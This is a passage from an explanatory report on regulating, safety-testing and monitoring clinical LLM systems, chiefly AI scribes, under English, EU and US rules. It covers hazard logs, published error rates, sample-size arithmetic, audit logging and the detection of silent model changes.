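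NHS England also expects hospitals to audit notes, review incident reports and check that the product works for patients with different accents, using data they collect and analyse independently of the maker. Pilots must meet the same requirements and may last no more than four months. Hospitals can consult a national registry of scribe suppliers, but suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only a preliminary check that their submissions are complete. The registry also required at least Class I medical device registration, which makes little sense for products that the MHRA does not regard as medical devices.

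On the day the MHRA published its guidance, the two bodies wrote jointly to NHS chief executives. Their letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), asks boards to make sure that clinicians review every output before relying on it, staff know how to report incidents, and someone checks whether new functions have turned the product into a medical device. It also says contracts should let the hospital audit the product and deal with poor performance, including when the maker updates the AI model. This contract requirement is probably the most useful item in the letter, but it helps only if the vendor knows the model has changed, so the vendor needs a similar clause in its own contract with the model provider.

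The letter does not specify an acceptable error rate or how many notes to audit. A hospital that checks ten notes a year and one that checks a hundred a week could therefore both say that they monitor their scribe.

### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. Its call for evidence ran from December to February and drew 761 responses. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, 65% said more postmarket surveillance was needed, and 61% thought the clinical evidence requirements were insufficient.

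These respondents volunteered and could skip any question, so the percentages don't measure opinion among NHS staff or the public. In MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), most health professionals, providers and companies wanted "significant reform" without a complete overhaul, while patients and the public were almost evenly divided between significant reform (34%) and an overhaul (35%).

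The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The most novel is staged authorisation, which it compared to a learner driver's L-plates, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had performed safely in practice. According to HTN, the early sites would be providers that can show they are ready to manage AI.

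The FDA's discussion paper considers a similar approach, accepting less evidence before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. The British version limits how many patients an early failure can reach, but its small supervised stage will miss rare errors. Early sites with strong digital teams may also get better results than hospitals that join later.

The Commission also wants AI devices to be monitored continuously throughout their use. Makers would report on performance more regularly and would have a process for reporting any decline in performance before it harmed anyone. They could also get planned changes authorised in advance. The public could look up adverse incidents for a particular device, and the MHRA could fine makers that broke the rules. The Commission is also concerned that regulators know little about the risks and benefits of Class I AI products, because so many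 enter the market on their makers' own declarations.

The Commission proposed that makers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators share responsibility, each with distinct duties. Contracts between makers and providers would state which party runs each risk control, so that frontline staff do not have to manage everything after deployment. The Commission also asked the health department to work with other bodies on redress for patients who receive substandard care.

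It remains unsettled who is liable when a patient is harmed. Respondents to the call for evidence variously named the clinician, the provider and the manufacturer. Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality*, a response to those findings, argued that the biggest risk is poorly defined responsibility, not shared responsibility. If a contract requires both parties to "monitor accuracy", each may assume that the other is reading the notes. NHS England tells hospitals that they may still be liable for claims arising from AI products because some duties of care to patients cannot be delegated.

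Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient-safety risks in England, welcomed the report and announced an investigation into ambient scribes in hospitals (*Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, 2026). It considers the scribes' safety implications not fully understood.

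The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Accepting them did not change the law. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) lists the first steps:

- The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices.
- It will begin consulting in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them.
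- The third phase of its AI Airlock, a programme for testing regulatory methods with developers, will examine how to monitor devices after release.
- The government will explore staged authorisation, with no date for its introduction.

The 2027 consultation matters most for scribes. The Commission's proposals for continuous monitoring apply to medical devices, so they will not cover a scribe that only summarises unless the MHRA or Parliament changes the boundary drawn in July between medical devices and other software.

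### How the EU's device and AI laws combine

A clinical LLM system in the EU may have to satisfy two laws. The Medical Device Regulation determines whether it is a medical device and, if so, its class. That result then determines whether the system is "high-risk" under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024.

Under Rule 11 of the device regulation, software is at least Class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It is Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and Class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. A notified body, the EU's equivalent of a British approved body, must certify software in Class IIa and above.

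Unlike US law, the EU regulation has no exemption for advice that a clinician can check independently. The warfarin adviser that could fall outside FDA device rules would therefore need a notified body's certificate in the EU. In Great Britain it would probably be a self-declared Class I device, because the older British rules place software in Class IIa mainly when it is used for diagnosis or monitoring.

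The status of scribes is less certain. EU guidance excludes software that only stores, transmits or searches for data, but writing a summary does more than that. A maker could still argue, as the MHRA does, that documentation is not a medical purpose. If a notified body or national authority disagreed, a scribe that is unregulated in Great Britain could be a Class IIa device in France.

Device makers must already have a postmarket surveillance plan after release. They must also update a safety report at least every two years for Class IIa devices and at least every year for Classes IIb and III. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are the same as in Britain. Makers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. This requirement suits language models, whose errors may each be minor but become more frequent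 after an update, though it depends on hospitals reporting the small errors they notice. The regulation requires national governments to encourage hospitals and clinicians to report. Some countries, including Germany, oblige them to report suspected serious incidents.

An AI medical device is high-risk under the AI Act if a notified body must assess it, which covers most systems that advise on diagnosis or treatment. The maker must then manage risks, document the training and test data, design the system so that people can oversee it, and build in automatic logging. The maker can combine the AI Act's postmarket monitoring plan with the one required by medical device rules, and one notified body assesses both sets of requirements. To avoid duplicate incident reports, the AI Act requires a separate report for medical devices only when an incident breaches fundamental rights, for example through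 unlawful discrimination.

The hospital's duties under the AI Act are more specific than anything in US law. It must follow the maker's instructions, assign trained staff with the authority to oversee the system, and monitor how the system performs. If staff see a serious risk, they must suspend use and tell the maker and the authorities. The hospital must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, but clinical harm can take longer than that to appear. If a model's summary omits a lung nodule in January and the patient develops symptoms the following year, the hospital may already have deleted the record of that summary.

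These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the AI Act, they were originally due to start in August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates.

| Obligation | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Device certification, surveillance and incident reports | Already in force | Unchanged |
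| Makers and hospitals ensure that staff understand the AI they use | February 2025 | Commission proposed softening this duty |
| Foundation-model providers document their models for firms that build on them | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Makers ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for emergency triage systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
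| High-risk duties for AI medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Hospitals that use AI for emergency triage should check the current consolidated text of the Act, since the original date for those systems has passed. The high-risk rules will generally exempt products already on the market when the rules start, until the maker significantly changes the design. This gives makers a reason to release products early and then avoid major changes, even though a medical model may need regular updates to stay accurate.

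Foundation-model providers must give product vendors up-to-date information about their models' capabilities and limits, but hospitals have no equivalent right to this information. The FDA would leave disclosure to vendors to a voluntary file.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed removing medical devices from the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements and giving itself the power to add AI rules through device law instead. If adopted, the change would spare makers some duplication, but it could also remove the hospital duties described above unless the new rules restored them. A new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the national laws that implement it, a patient injured by a defective scribe could seek compensation from the maker whether or not the scribe was a medical device.

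### One scribe under three sets of rules

The table describes a scribe that transcribes and summarises consultations for a clinician to review. The scribe's maker claims no medical purpose for it. The EU has two rows because the scribe's status there is uncertain.

| Jurisdiction | What the maker must do | What the hospital must do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Protect patient data; probably no FDA duties | Keep accurate, authenticated records; obtain consent to record where state law requires it |
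| England | Produce a DCB0129 hazard log and safety case | Produce a DCB0160 hazard log and safety case; assess data protection; monitor the scribe in use |
| EU, if not a device | Protect patient data | Assess data protection; make sure staff understand the tool |
| EU, if a Class IIa device | Obtain certification, run postmarket surveillance and report serious incidents; add AI Act logs and risk controls from August 2028 | Report incidents where national law requires it; from August 2028, oversee and monitor the scribe and keep logs for six months |

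## Testing a system before clinicians use it

England's safety standards require a hospital to argue in writing that its AI scribe is safe enough, but the hospital must decide what evidence would make that argument convincing.

The argument covers one hazard at a time. A hazard is a situation that could harm a patient, and a cause is anything that could create that situation. Controls make the harm less likely or less severe, and residual risk is the risk that remains once they are in place. Test results provide the evidence that the controls work as well as assumed in the hazard log.

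### A missing penicillin allergy

NHS England lists missing critical information among the hazards hospitals should consider for AI scribes. For example, a patient might tell her doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell. If the scribe leaves this out of the draft note and the doctor signs it without noticing, another doctor could later read the note, see no allergy and prescribe amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin.

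The risk matrix in the NHS's *Core Information Standard* combines severity and likelihood into a score from 1 to 5. The death of one patient counts as "major", the second-highest severity level. A major harm scores 5 if its likelihood is very high, 4 if high, 3 if medium or low, and 2 if very low. Scores of 4 and 5 are unacceptable. A score of 3 is acceptable only when reducing the risk further is impractical, and a score of 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing the risk further outweighs the benefit.

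The entry below follows the main columns of the hazard log in the NHS's *111 Referral Standard*. The scores are illustrative.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The signed note omits a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned |
| Causes | Speech recognition mishears the drug; the model drops the remark as irrelevant; an interpreter leaves it out |
| Effect | A later prescriber gives the patient penicillin, and she dies of an allergic reaction |
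| Initial risk | Major severity, medium likelihood: 3 |
| Controls | The prompt requires an allergy line in every note; the doctor checks the draft and updates the record's allergy list; prescribing software checks that list; staff ask about allergies before giving a drug |
| Residual risk | Major severity, very low likelihood: 2, if testing supports it |

Cutting the likelihood from medium to low would not change the score. The hospital has to show that the harm is very unlikely, and some of these controls are weaker than they look.

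Prescribing software typically checks a structured allergy list, not the text of old notes. If an AI scribe omits an allergy from its draft note, the alert still works as long as the allergy is already on the list. An allergy the patient is mentioning for the first time triggers an alert only if the doctor adds it. A doctor who trusts the draft may forget to do this, so one lapse of attention can defeat both the doctor's review of the draft and the alert.

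Review also fails when the doctor never heard the correct information, such as a patient's allergy. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits containing 20 interpreter errors. The scribes repeated 11 and 12 of them in their notes, including 8 and 10 of the 10 errors in which the interpreter misreported the patient's words. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language is unlikely to catch these errors, because the note matches what the interpreter said.

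*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adds a score for how hard an error is to notice, which the NHS matrix does not score separately. The method scores 14 types of error for occurrence, severity and detectability. The researchers tried it on 36 discharge summaries that a language model wrote from the records of four patients in Geneva. Reviewers reached moderate to substantial agreement on which errors were present. Four patients are too few to estimate error rates, but the detectability score is useful for omissions, which readers easily miss.

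The following evidence would reasonably justify going live, as far as this hazard is concerned:

- In 300 scripted consultations that each mention a penicillin allergy, in varied accents and wording, the draft includes it every time.
- When testers remove the allergy from some drafts, clinicians working at normal speed notice often enough to meet a threshold the hospital set in advance.
- Staff in a pilot add new allergies to the structured list, and the prescribing alert then fires for every penicillin.
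- The vendor agrees to announce changes to the model or prompt, so that the hospital can repeat the scripted test.

If clinicians miss most of the altered drafts, the hospital can't count their review as an effective control, and the residual risk probably stays at 3. The people who want the tool shouldn't make that judgement alone. Joyce and colleagues recommend that the deployment team document the known risks and that a separate governance team, preferably with no shared members, oversee the deployment.

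### From benchmarks to a supervised pilot

Testing usually moves from artificial cases towards real care.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks: standard tasks with agreed answers | Gaps in knowledge; differences between versions | Performance with the hospital's own patients and records |
| Retrospective cases: past material from the hospital | Errors on local cases, including rare ones that testers select | Faults in live data feeds; how clinicians respond |
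| Shadow deployment: live cases, hidden outputs | Accuracy on current patients; missing data; delays | Whether clinicians catch errors or change their decisions |
| Supervised pilot: a few clinicians use the outputs | Editing, time saved, errors that survive review | Rare harms; how less enthusiastic users behave |

The ten elements the FDA has proposed for benchmarking go well beyond exam questions, but a system that scores well may still not perform as well at a particular hospital. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of Epic's sepsis model, a conventional prediction program. The AUC, a measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The vendor reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers at Michigan Medicine measured 0.63 on their own patients, after hundreds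 of health systems had already installed the model.

*Evaluation and Monitoring* recommends that hospitals test a system on their own past cases. For language models, it also recommends red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful outputs. AI scribes are harder to test on past cases because the tests need recordings of consultations. OLVG, for example, deletes its audio after a week, so it has no library of past consultations to test on.

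Shadow deployment, in which a system runs on live cases without clinicians seeing its output, can reveal faults that tests on past cases miss. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting a kidney obstruction in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance, on live cases because the patients' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of live cases. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that an NHS team also ran chest X-ray software in shadow deployment and used the findings to prepare its DCB0160 safety case.

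The method is still uncommon and unstandardised. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, cites a review that found only 75 of them across 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that teams differ greatly in how they run the trials and measure success.

An AI scribe suits shadow deployment fairly well. Doctors write their notes as usual, and reviewers later compare the scribe's hidden drafts with the recordings, provided that patients consented. A question-answering tool is harder to test this way because a clinician's second question would normally depend on the first answer, which the clinician doesn't see. Hidden outputs also can't cause automation bias, so shadow deployment can't test how well clinicians review the output, which is the control most hospitals rely on.

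In a pilot, clinicians see and use the system's outputs. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a limited rollout with stopping criteria that the organisation defines beforehand. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) followed a language model inside a health record through 4.5 months of live use and tracked whether clinicians accepted each answer. Acceptance is a good measure of usefulness, but a clinician may accept a wrong answer that sounds right.

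Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how hard it is to carry a safety measure through every stage of testing. The London children's hospital tested a scribe from Tortus AI, first in a sandbox without patients and then in 48 simulated consultations with actors. In the simulations, the share of clinic notes that raters scored good or very good rose from 43% to 100%. In the next stage, with 11 clinicians and 98 families in real clinics, the scores did not improve consistently. Clinicians had corrected the documents before anyone scored them, and agreement between the raters was very poor.

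The hospital then dropped the scoring. In its final and largest trial, across nine NHS sites, it assessed note quality only through surveys and interviews. At the core sites, the median share of consultation time spent on direct care rose from 70.0% to 86.5%, which is good evidence that the scribe let clinicians spend more of the visit with patients. But the trial did not objectively measure how often the drafts were wrong.

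### Why a test of the foundation model is not enough

The other parts of a clinical LLM system can matter as much as the foundation model, so a hospital may not be able to skip this work just by choosing a model that has done well in published tests.

Testing GPT-4 by itself would not have predicted how doctors performed with it in two trials of diagnostic reasoning described in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). In a 2024 randomised trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above doctors using conventional resources, but doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points above them, a difference that chance could explain. A later trial used the same cases and scoring, but the doctor and the model assessed each case separately before the model wrote a synthesis of both assessments. Doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% using conventional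 resources.

*Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that different models produced different notes from the same prompt. A safety case should therefore identify the model version, prompt, retrieval library and workflow that the hospital tested.

### The 2025 summarisation study

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) provides the most detailed public evidence on prompts. Its 18 experiments used 25 consultations each, mostly mock primary care visits, and produced 450 pairs of transcripts and notes. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, now several generations old.

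Fifty doctors reviewed the notes, with two checking each of the 12,999 sentences against the transcript and marking any unsupported sentence as a hallucination. They also checked 49,590 transcript sentences for relevant information missing from the notes. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected.

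The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 note sentences (1.47%), of which 84 (44%) were major. They found 1,712 omitted transcript sentences (3.45%), of which 286 (16.7%) were major. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major. But major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

The percentages also look more reassuring than they should, because they are per sentence and a note has about 29 sentences. The average note had 0.42 hallucinations and 0.82 major errors of either kind. These averages include early prompts, a workflow that failed and apparently some notes that clinicians wrote, so they don't describe any one product.

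The effect of changing the prompt or workflow was large. Each figure below is a count over 25 notes.

| Change | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New template and more detailed style rules | 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing the note | 4 → 25 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| Better instructions for notes in a fixed data format | 4 → 3 (including minor ones) | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

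The new style rules included the prompt control from the penicillin example, an instruction to always record whether the patient has drug allergies. Several instructions changed at once, though, so the experiment can't show which helped. Extracting the facts first made every kind of error more common, even though it sounds like a sensible safeguard. A vendor that made such a change without retesting could do considerable damage while believing it had improved the product.

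Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best versions made fewer errors than people do, citing an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. Their own comparison was less clear, because the notes clinicians wrote from the transcripts had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. The team also refined its prompts on the same consultations it used to test them, which tends to make the final version look better than it is.

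All the authors worked for Tortus AI, the company whose scribe Great Ormond Street tested, and Dominic Pimenta is its chief executive. The baseline prompts came from the company's product. The paper discloses the employment but declares no competing interests, which is hard to accept when the results support the employer's product. The double review and the published prompts make the counts more credible, and the team deserves credit for reporting the failed experiment, but the comparison with human notes deserves more caution.

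### Measurements published in 2026

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) measured errors in notes from real visits. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real but misplaced or misattributed information in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), at least one error posed a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

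The 11.5% is a share of notes, while Asgari and colleagues' 1.47% is a share of sentences, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Asgari and colleagues counted 42 hallucinations per 100 notes. They probably found more because two reviewers compared every sentence with a transcript, while the Davis physicians relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit.

If the 5.3% rate held for all 7,545 drafts, about 400 contained a potentially serious error. Physicians could correct them, but 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data went into the record unchanged. Many of those drafts may have needed no changes. The physicians were volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested, so the error rate for the whole hospital could be higher or lower.

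Other recent figures also measure different things. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports 46 errors in 2,160 data points from simulated medication histories, including 36 wrong entries rather than omissions. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of surveyed staff had seen hallucinations, but this figure does not measure the share of notes affected. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for summarisation research, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only two of which tested a model on another institution's data and only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

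A hospital therefore can't copy a published error rate into its hazard log. It has to count errors in its own notes and work out how many notes it needs to check.

### How many clean notes are enough

Suppose clinicians review *n* randomly chosen notes and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the probability of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

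(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

| Notes reviewed, no serious errors | Highest rate still plausible | Serious errors per 100,000 notes at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 11,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The first row applies to Asgari and colleagues' best result. Their final data-format prompt produced no major omissions in 25 notes, but this result is consistent with a true rate of one note in nine. On their risk scale, an error that occurs in fewer than 1% of outputs also has a "very low" likelihood. A hospital that produces 100,000 notes a year could have 900 serious errors and remain below that threshold.

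The rule of three assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 6,000 notes with no serious errors found, instead of 3,000. If reviewers notice every serious error and find one, the requirement rises from 3,000 notes to about 4,700. The notes must all come from one version of the system, because a sample that spans an update mixes two error rates.

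Few hospitals could review 3,000 notes before going live. Each of the 31 Davis physicians would have had to rate about 97 notes to reach that total, and the median physician rated 11. Asgari and colleagues paid doctors £5 per note. At that rate, having two reviewers check all 3,000 notes would cost £30,000 before any senior review, and the hospital would have to pay again after a major update.

Scripted tests are much more efficient than random review for checking a known hazard. Suppose one visit in 200 includes a new penicillin allergy. If the scribe records the allergy in all 300 scripted consultations, its omission rate is probably below 1%, so fewer than one visit in 20,000 should produce a draft that omits a new penicillin allergy. Random review would need 60,000 clean notes to support the same conclusion. The calculation assumes that real patients are no harder to understand than the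 scripts.

Testers cannot write a script for an error that nobody has anticipated. If such an error is rare, it will probably first appear after the hospital starts using the system, so finding it depends on monitoring after that point.

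## Logging use and detecting changes in performance

When an unexpected error turns up in live use, someone has to work out how it happened, and the signed clinical note rarely provides enough information. If a penicillin allergy is missing from the note, the model may have left it out of the draft, or the doctor may have deleted it. Finding out which happened requires a log, a stored record of what the system received, what it produced and what happened next.

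### What one log entry must hold

| Part of the entry | What investigators can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether an update came before the error, and which other notes the same version drafted |
| Full prompt, including the transcript | Whether the allergy reached the model, and whether the instructions still asked for an allergy line |
| Retrieved records | Whether an outdated allergy list contradicted the patient |
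| Output before editing | Whether the model left the allergy out |
| Clinician's edits | Whether the doctor removed the allergy, or signed the draft unchanged |
| Eventual outcome | Whether the patient later received penicillin and came to harm |

Each log entry has to contain the model's draft, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently, so rerunning it may not reproduce the error. If the hospital has deleted the audio, even a complete entry can't show whether the software transcribed the patient's words correctly.

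Electronic record systems keep audit logs of who opened a chart and when, but these don't capture the use of AI models. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) proposed MedLog, a common format for recording this use. They modelled it on syslog, the standard that lets computers on a network send event messages to a central server.

Under MedLog, software creates a record each time a model runs. The record has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model and its version, the user, the target (usually a patient), the inputs, internal artifacts such as retrieved passages, the outputs, the outcomes, and user feedback. The software sends the first message to the log when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model then crashes. Later messages carry the same identifier, which lets a hospital add an outcome months afterwards. Clinicians' edits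 have no separate field but would probably go under outcomes, which can include what clinicians do in the patient's record after seeing an output.

Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four places. One was an intensive care unit in Bern, where a conventional prediction model warned of circulatory failure. Even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was under 2 hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. Doctors could have mistaken the falling score for improvement when it only reflected old data. Earlier tests had largely failed to detect the problem because they excluded times when key measurements were missing.

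Only the San Diego pilot used a language model, which answered questions about patients' charts for a sepsis quality report. The log held 3,766 model calls for 48 patients. Repeated answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time overall, but only 86.4% on whether a note described an infection. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, since a model can repeat the same wrong answer. None of the pilots logged a scribe, so the case for using MedLog to investigate faulty notes is based on its design.

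### Storage and privacy costs

Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog would produce gigabytes to terabytes of data per hospital per day. Text is a small part of that. If each scribe note took up 100 kilobytes in the log, 100,000 notes a year would need 10 gigabytes. Audio, images and the long traces of systems that call a model many times would need far more.

To save space, a hospital can store pointers to chart data instead of copies. It can also keep full records during pilots and after updates, then keep only a sample, and delete detailed records sooner than summaries. Each of these measures can remove evidence that an investigation needs. A pointer to an allergy list won't recover the list the model used if someone has since corrected it and the record system doesn't preserve the old version. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that sampling weighted towards high-risk cases misses failures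 in interactions that look routine. A note with a missing allergy is one example. For a scribe, where the text costs little to store, it seems better to keep every entry until most harms would have surfaced.

Privacy is the harder problem, because the log stores confidential information in a second place and shows which clinicians sign drafts without changing them. Noori and colleagues recommend encryption, access limited by role, and the same legal protections as the patient record. They also want clinicians well represented in the bodies that govern the log, since staff may avoid the tool if they expect managers to use the log against them. A large store of prompts and answers could also help someone copy the model.

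When a hospital's own software calls a model through a gateway, the hospital can log the calls there. For a rented AI scribe, the hospital needs a contract that gives it access to the vendor's records.

### What to measure

Timothy Keyes, a data scientist at Stanford Health Care, described three layers of monitoring in a 2025 talk. The table shows how they apply to an AI scribe.

| Layer | Possible measures | What they can miss |
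|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Late or failed drafts; missing chart data; notes filed in the wrong place | Fluent drafts that are wrong |
| Output quality | Omissions and fabrications in a reviewed sample; how much clinicians edit | Errors that reviewers and clinicians overlook |
| Effect on care | Time spent on notes; incidents traced to a note; missed follow-up | Whether the scribe or something else caused the change |

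The first layer is the easiest to automate, and the last takes the longest to give results. Linking a model's output to what later happens to the patient is difficult because any harm may be recorded at another hospital, and the clinician may have acted for reasons unrelated to the output.

A good result on one measure can also hide a failure. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit organisation, describes a model for predicting heart failure readmissions whose AUC passed the usual threshold, even though most of its high-risk flags were wrong.

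The edit rate is an especially ambiguous measure for language models. If clinicians edit a smaller share of drafts, the drafts may have improved or clinicians may have stopped reading them. The hospital can tell which by having reviewers check some of the unedited notes.

### Why older drift methods fit poorly

Methods for detecting drift were developed for models that do one job. A sepsis model, for example, uses the same set of measurements for every patient to calculate a risk score. Hospital staff soon learn which patients had sepsis, so they can check whether the inputs still resemble the training data and whether the scores still match the outcomes.

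Monitoring a model's inputs can work well. Noori and colleagues describe how Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, did this for a model that predicts hospital admissions. In mid-2023 it detected a shift in one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase, and staff traced it to a new testing kit that laboratories had introduced in March. The shift had little effect on the predictions, but the same change in a more influential input could have had a larger effect.

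Changes in performance are harder to detect in a language model. Its input is free text with no fixed list of measurements, and its developer rarely discloses the training text, so a hospital usually has no baseline for comparison. Many different summaries of the same text can be correct, and no later laboratory result shows whether a given summary was. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that drift can start in the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, connected tools, users' feedback or the rules on refusals.

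Building a separate monitor for each task also takes a lot of work. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for software that detects brain bleeds on scans. Five other models check the same scan, and if they disagree with the main software, the system alerts the radiologist to look again. The five models need labelled scans for training. Each new use would need its own labelled set, and a chatbot that answers any question has no bounded set of cases to label.

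### Rerunning a fixed test set

Providers can change a model while customers keep using the same name. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, points out that "GPT-4" has referred to several versions, and that its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Those versions had different labels, so an attentive customer could have known about the change.

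In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes in models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve particular models, and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the first fragment of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers reported a change only when the shift was far larger than an endpoint's usual variation.

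The study found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. No provider confirmed a change, although two replied that they could not share details. All but three were in models with public weights, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The finding is therefore most worrying for hospitals whose vendor rents such a model from a hosting company.

This check costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $332 for asking 100 algebra questions every hour. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through one large gateway returned the probabilities it needs, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. Both methods can detect a change, but they can't show what changed or whether clinical notes got worse.

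A hospital can use a fixed test set to detect changes in the system's performance. It assembles cases with agreed answers and runs them through the complete product several times to learn how much the scores normally vary. It then reruns the cases on a schedule. Because the cases stay the same, a drop in scores beyond the normal variation points to a change in the model, the vendor's prompt or another part of the system.

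The 300 scripted consultations for the penicillin hazard could serve this purpose. Suppose the scribe originally recorded the allergy every time, and a silent update made it omit 1% of allergies. One rerun would have a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of showing at least one omission. If the new omission rate were 0.1%, the chance would fall to 26%, and weekly reruns would take about four weeks on average to show the first omission.

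Repeated tests on clinical cases have found changes in performance. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* tested GPT-4 on the same classification task in September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025, and found that its agreement, sensitivity and specificity all differed significantly. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* repeated 12 scenarios between April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed seven answers, Copilot five and ChatGPT four, and some of the new answers were further from the guidelines. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, so a hospital needs to measure that variation first.

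Hospitals need to revise the test cases when guidelines change and keep them private so that vendors can't tune their products to them. Hospitals still need to monitor live use separately.

### Capability-based monitoring

Live monitoring becomes a burden when a hospital uses one model for dozens of tasks. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose organising the monitoring by the model abilities that multiple tasks rely on.

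Kellogg and colleagues argue that general language models will not necessarily get worse as patients change. Developers expect this decline in a single-task model because it is fitted to one population, but a general model was not trained for a particular clinical task or population. Its performance still varies with prompts, new medical knowledge and the setting, in ways that are hard to predict. They also reason that one weakness can affect several tasks, because many tasks draw on the same abilities. Monitoring each task separately would leave too little evidence in each to detect that weakness.

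They therefore recommend grouping tasks that use the same model and similar capabilities, of which they list eight families.

| Capability family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Summarisation | Summaries of a hospital stay; ambient scribes |
| Information extraction | Matching patients to trials; filling registries |
| Classification | Sorting patients' messages; medical coding |
| Decision support and question answering | Answering patients' questions |
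| Simplification | Patient education; discharge instructions |
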